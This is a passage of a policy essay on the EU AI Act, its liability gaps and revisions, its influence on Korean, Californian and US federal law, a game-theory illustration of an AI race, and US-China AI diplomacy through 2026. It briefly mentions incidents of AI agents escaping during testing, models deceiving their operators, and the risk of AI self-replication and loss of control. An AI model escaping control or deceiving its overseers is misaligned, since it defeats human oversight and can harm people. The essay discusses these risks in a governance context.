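The new directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data. It would help the families of the children on the bus, but not people refused a loan by a biased algorithm. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for such claims in 2022 but abandoned it in 2025. That directive would have made it easier to get evidence from a company and link its fault to the harm. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and the AI Act negotiator Brando Benifei discuss this gap amid renewed calls for legislation. The incidents with escaped agents have widened the debate to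 include harm that a system causes during testing, before anyone has bought it.

### Mistakes last too

Bad clauses can last for the same reasons as good ones. Freitas-Groff found much the same persistence across policy topics and political leanings, so advocates cannot assume that their errors will be corrected over time.

Mazzini, the AI Act's principal drafter, is now critical of it. In *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, he told Spence that the EU's approach was "too complex, too broad and too rigid and bureaucratic to adjust". One example is the ban on using biometric data to infer characteristics such as race. He says the rule sounds sensible, but it applies whatever the purpose, and a developer may need to detect race in order to find and correct racial bias. He would have started sector by sector, with a few clear high-risk uses, and refined the rules from there. That is nearly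 the opposite of the broad founding statute that Moës and Brown wanted to influence.

Mike Masnick argued at Techdirt in August 2026 that the rules on marking AI-generated content answer a threat that never really materialised and will burden people who use the tools properly. If he is right, the Omnibus could have removed a mistake but only delayed it by four months for some companies. Constantin (2026) reports in *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework* that Clegg, formerly Meta's head of global affairs, has called the Act a "dog's dinner" built before ChatGPT.

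Defenders of the Act usually reply that it includes procedures for correcting it. As passed in 2024, it requires the Commission to review the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices every year and to evaluate the whole law every four years. The Commission can also add or remove high-risk uses by delegated act. So Mazzini's "too rigid" is not quite fair as a description of the legal text.

It may be fair as a description of how Brussels behaves. Silicon Continent acknowledged in 2025 that the Commission had the power to take many systems out of the stricter categories, but doubted it would do so, because the people who had fought over the Act's wording would have to admit error. Two months later the Commission proposed the Omnibus, which passed in about eight months. The EU can evidently reopen a law quickly when enough governments want it to. It mostly used the opportunity to delay the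 rules, and Erixon, in *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*, had already objected that a pause improves nothing by itself. The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025) likewise asked for mechanisms to track the law's effects and change course, and called the claim that the Act is "future-proof" an illusion.

Frequent correction also has drawbacks. European officials present stable rules as an attraction for investors, according to Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* (2026), and a company that prepared early for August 2026 has reason to regret it. A reasonable compromise for someone in Moës's position is to put the aim in the statute, such as requiring developers to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of a model, and to leave numbers and lists to instruments that officials can revise. The rules on general-purpose AI already work roughly like this.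 The protection they provide then depends on who is in the AI Office when the numbers come up for revision, which is another reason to have people there who care about the subject.

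## Influencing other countries and easing the race

Moës and Brown thought European AI rules could influence other countries, and that governments could stop pushing each other to develop AI faster. Someone worried about AGI needs at least one of these to happen, because even a lasting EU law binds only companies that do business in the EU, and most of the strongest AI models come from American and Chinese companies.

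### The Brussels and Sacramento effects

The Brussels effect, a term the law professor Anu Bradford coined in 2012, is the spread of EU rules to countries outside the EU. Companies may follow the rules everywhere because they want to keep selling in Europe and find it cheaper to run one version of a product than two. Foreign lawmakers may also copy the text of the rules.

In the Future of Life Institute episode, Moës gave the General Data Protection Regulation as an example of European rules influencing companies and legislators abroad. He said big American companies had adapted to it to keep their access to Europe, and Microsoft had extended its main rights to customers worldwide. The Commission was also proud that legislators from Brazil, Japan and India had come to get the text for use in their own debates.

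Brown added the example of California, whose Consumer Privacy Act replicated much of the EU regulation. Both laws let people see and delete the data a company holds on them. But a company in the EU needs a legal ground, such as consent, before it collects personal data, while a company in California can generally collect the data first and let people opt out of its sale. Brown proposed also speaking of a "Sacramento effect", after the state capital. He said California's economy would rank sixth or seventh in the world if it were a country (official figures put it nearer fifth), and few companies could afford to give up both the Californian and EU markets.

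He wasn't sure the EU and California would keep legislating first, because criticism of their two privacy laws might lead other governments to act early.

Foreign lawmakers have borrowed the structure of the EU's AI Act more than its strictness. South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024. Like the EU's law, it singles out risky uses, requires labels on AI-generated content and adds duties for models trained with large amounts of computation. But it bans no uses of AI, and its fines are capped at 30 million won, about $20,000, while the AI Act's go up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Korea also set its computing threshold at 10^26 operations, the figure from Biden's revoked executive order. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that is closer to the EU's law, with a banned tier and a high-risk tier, but the Chamber of Deputies had not voted on it by the end of 2025.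 Japan passed an AI law in 2025 that imposes no fines.

Brown's doubt about first movers has held up, though not for the reason he gave. Korea borrowed from the EU, but its rules for high-risk AI will have been in force for almost two years before the EU's are. Korea's law took effect in January 2026, with a grace period before any fines, whereas the EU has postponed its high-risk duties to December 2027.

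Whether companies apply EU rules everywhere depends on the rule. A developer trains a large model once and sells it in many countries, so if EU law requires testing the model for dangerous abilities before release, users in Texas benefit too. But a company can easily show a notice that users are talking to a chatbot only in Europe. Companies can also withhold products from the EU, as Meta did in 2024 with some Llama models, blaming unpredictable regulation. The rules that people worried about AGI care about most are among the hardest to confine to one region, which is mildly good news for them.

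California's main AI safety law, SB 53 of September 2025, has a lot in common with the EU's Code of Practice. Both call for developers of the most capable models to write down how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, including loss of control, and to report serious incidents to a public authority. California makes large developers publish these frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for not following them. Unlike the Code, SB 53 does not call for outside evaluators.

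Copying probably explains little of the resemblance. Several developers had published safety frameworks before either text existed, and at a 2024 summit in Seoul sixteen companies had promised to publish them, so the EU and California were both turning existing practice into rules. The Sacramento effect is clearer within the United States. New York's governor signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. California also has an advantage over the EU because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there.

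### Washington against the states

Brown did not discuss how Congress could weaken the Sacramento effect by pre-empting (overriding) state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026) recounts. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge them, and he made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override laws like Colorado's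 AI Act wherever they conflicted.

None of these is a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, denies that a president or an agency can override state law in this way. Pressure may still work. Colorado's 2024 act was probably the American law most similar to the EU's high-risk rules. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department challenged it in court, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law based on notices. But legislators had already postponed the act once, so the lawsuits may only have sped up its replacement.

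The leading bill in Congress comes from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Their draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The later version, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, much of which SB 53 also covers. In November Trahan called instead for "floor preemption," which would leave stricter state laws in force and override only weaker ones.

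Broadband Breakfast expects the new Democratic House to take up the question in January 2027. If the national law set only a minimum standard, California could keep leading. The bill's current wording would make it hard for the state to go further than it already has, although a national law so close to SB 53 would be the Sacramento effect's biggest success.

### Europe without leading AI companies

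Many people who worry about AGI doubt that Europe is worth their time. They argue that the EU is not an AI superpower and that the governments that matter will be those with the leading developers on their territory. Someone raised this objection with FLI's Brussels staff in their January 2022 thread.

Brakel and Uuk called it an important argument but replied that the EU could still play a major role. They cited the Brussels effect, the open policy window, the value of trying out regulation in the EU, and Europe's place in the semiconductor supply chain. (The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.) A European also usually has better career prospects in Brussels than in Washington or Beijing, and with so few people doing the work, even a less important region could be the right place for them.

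The personal reason is sound, but it only helps Europeans decide where to work. The chip machines give more power to the Dutch government, which licenses ASML's exports, than to anyone in Brussels. Most of the reply therefore depends on access to the European market. That source of influence is limited, because a company could build a very capable model, use it only in its own offices in San Francisco, and sell nothing in Europe.

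The AI Act also excludes military and national security uses, so it can do very little about competition between armed forces. Brakel acknowledged that the EU had limited influence over security, which is why FLI took its campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons to national capitals.

### Why states would race, and how they might stop

Brown warned that if two states or companies see a huge advantage in being first to a technology, they are more likely to cut corners on safety. Both guests disliked the popular story in which one country comes to dominate AI at everyone else's expense, and Brown argued that one state's gains need not reduce another's.

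Moës separated work that makes AI safer from work that makes it more capable. If a Chinese laboratory found a reliable way to stop models from deceiving their operators, American users would gain from it too, so China would lose nothing by sharing. But he thought states would race for raw capability. He concluded that the US and China could reach an agreement on safety that left out capability.

In practice, the two are hard to separate. Researchers trained models on people's ratings of the models' answers partly to make AI follow human wishes, and the same method made ChatGPT good enough to sell. A test of whether a model can break into a bank's software would also interest a military cyber unit.

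Moës also saw a slower danger. A government that believes in the race promotes its own systems as the world standard, so American and Chinese technology grow apart. Each country then needs the other less, and an open conflict would do it less harm. Moës placed this in the very long term, but the split in technology has come sooner. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

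Perry suggested that racing might be rational, at least for capability. Moës replied that this was true only while nobody could make binding promises. Fishermen who share a lake will each overfish if they expect the others to, but they may all accept quotas once there is an inspector they trust. Moës called whoever sets up such a body an "institutional entrepreneur". Both sides have to see the body as legitimate and commit to it, and it has to be able to enforce their promises. He admitted that this takes a lot of resources.

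He counted FLI and The Future Society among the organisations doing this. That seems too generous, because nonprofits can bring people together and draft proposals, but only governments can let inspectors into data centres or punish a state that cheats.

### An illustration with numbers

A small game with invented numbers shows how these remedies would work. Two states equally split a prize worth 10, unless one races alone and takes it all. Racing risks a catastrophe in which each state would lose L. The chance of catastrophe is 5% if one state races, 10% if both do and zero if neither does. A state's payoff is its share of the prize minus the chance of catastrophe times L.

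| Cost of catastrophe and own choice | Other state holds back | Other state races |
|---|---|---|
| L = 50, race | 7.5 | 0 |
| L = 50, hold back | 5 | −2.5 |
| L = 200, race | 0 | −15 |
| L = 200, hold back | 5 | −10 |

When L is 50 and the other state holds back, racing brings 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7.5, while holding back brings 5. If the other state races, racing brings 5 − 0.10 × 50 = 0, while holding back brings −2.5. Each state therefore races whatever the other does, and both end up with 0 when they could have had 5. Once L rises above 100, for example to 200, holding back is better whatever the other state does.

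Brown said that the case for racing depends on how much risk the players see in unaligned AI, so advocates could change the game by showing both sides that they might both lose. This remedy depends only on what governments believe, because it works by raising the loss they expect. If a state still put L at 50 but came to think the chances of catastrophe were 20% and 40%, it would face the same payoffs as at L = 200.

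Moës's institution could add a penalty without changing those beliefs. At L = 50, a state gains 2.5 by racing, whatever the other does, so any enforced penalty above 2.5 stops it. The remedies also complement each other, because at L = 80 the gain from racing is only 1 and a much smaller penalty would be enough.

A windfall clause is a company's advance pledge to share extreme profits from AI. Moës thought it dealt with who gets the money if AGI arrives safely and makes someone enormously rich, whereas he wanted to avoid catastrophe. He granted that the clause would somewhat weaken the incentive to build AGI, but thought it could not remove that incentive, because without AGI there would be nothing to share.

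The game gives the idea more support than he did. If a state that raced alone had to hand over more than a quarter of the prize, racing would no longer be worthwhile at L = 50. But the clause covers company profits, and a state can't hand over a quarter of a military lead. Somebody would also have to enforce the pledge, which leads back to Moës's institution.

Among other simplifications, the game assumes that everyone can see who is racing, but a country can hide a training run much more easily than a nuclear test. If inspectors caught a racing state only half the time, the penalty would have to exceed 5.

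Governments also disagree about the risk. Suppose one state puts L at 200 and its rival puts it at 50. The rival races and expects a payoff of 7.5, while the worried state holds back and expects −10. Convincing one government halves the chance of catastrophe, from 10% to 5%, but gives the other the whole prize. Few politicians would accept that, so Brown was right to speak of players on both sides.

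The race also has more than two players, since other countries could join and companies compete within each country. But companies may have more freedom to slow down than they usually admit. According to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that his company had slowed its AI development before and would do so again. Outsiders would find it hard to check the size of any slowdown.

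### Diplomacy since 2020

Brown pointed out that a US government commission on AI and national security had recommended talks with China and Russia on AI safety, both between private experts (known as Track 2) and between officials and outsiders (Track 1.5). His model was the Pugwash conferences, where American and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear and biological weapons throughout the Cold War. Moës also had hopes for the OECD, because the first Trump administration still worked with it and China took part as an observer.

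Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and other leading researchers from the West and China did start meeting in October 2023, at the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on red lines, including that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Broader Track 1.5 meetings have been vaguer about AI. About 40 people attended one in Beijing in August 2026, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026) mentions AI only in a list of topics that also includes healthcare and food security.

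In September 2026 Bengio addressed the Security Council as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI and called for AI that "demonstrably remains under our control". Roytburg observes that China's president, Xi Jinping, used almost the same words at the White House a day later. This is weak evidence that scientists influenced him, because the Chinese government had already used the phrase in an October 2023 policy document.

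The US and China talked about AI directly rather than through the OECD. The OECD mattered as a source of wording, such as the AI Act's definition of AI. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council against safety measures that become "instruments of denial of technology", a complaint about American limits on chip exports. Countries that share this complaint may prefer China's offer to the EU's rules.

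American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first talks on AI and issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Talks between the US and China sped up in September 2026, when Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called that week's talks the countries' first dialogue on AI, although they had already held one in Geneva. After a summit in Washington, both governments confirmed the incident channel and scheduled an AI dialogue for November, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. In 2020, Brown had praised a similar measure, a provision in an American defence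 act on dialogues between militaries, even with hostile states.

ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI's security risks in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. Moës suggested in 2020 that the two militaries might start discussing how to keep control of AI "literally from one day to the next". The agreement took more than six years and came from the presidents rather than the militaries, but he was right that rivals could agree on this.

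His distinction between safety and capability also predicted the content fairly well. The governments agreed on alerts and human control, and Bessent expected them to compare testing methods. But three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, and Bessent still insisted that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

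Nobody has yet built the enforcing body that Moës described. Public statements do not say who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how the military agreement will work. The Reuters report that AsiaOne carried after Shenzhen does not mention a separate session of the November dialogue. Before the September summit, Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

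Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed to the Security Council that countries start with narrow bans everyone could accept, such as one on using AI to make biological weapons. Next they would build ways to verify each other's compliance, and then set up a global alert system. The United States and China started with the alerts. An alert channel adds no penalty for racing in the game, so it does little to advance Moës's remedy. It may do more for Brown's, because a government that hears of serious incidents from its rival has a reason to raise its own estimate of the risk. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still have tariffs to settle.
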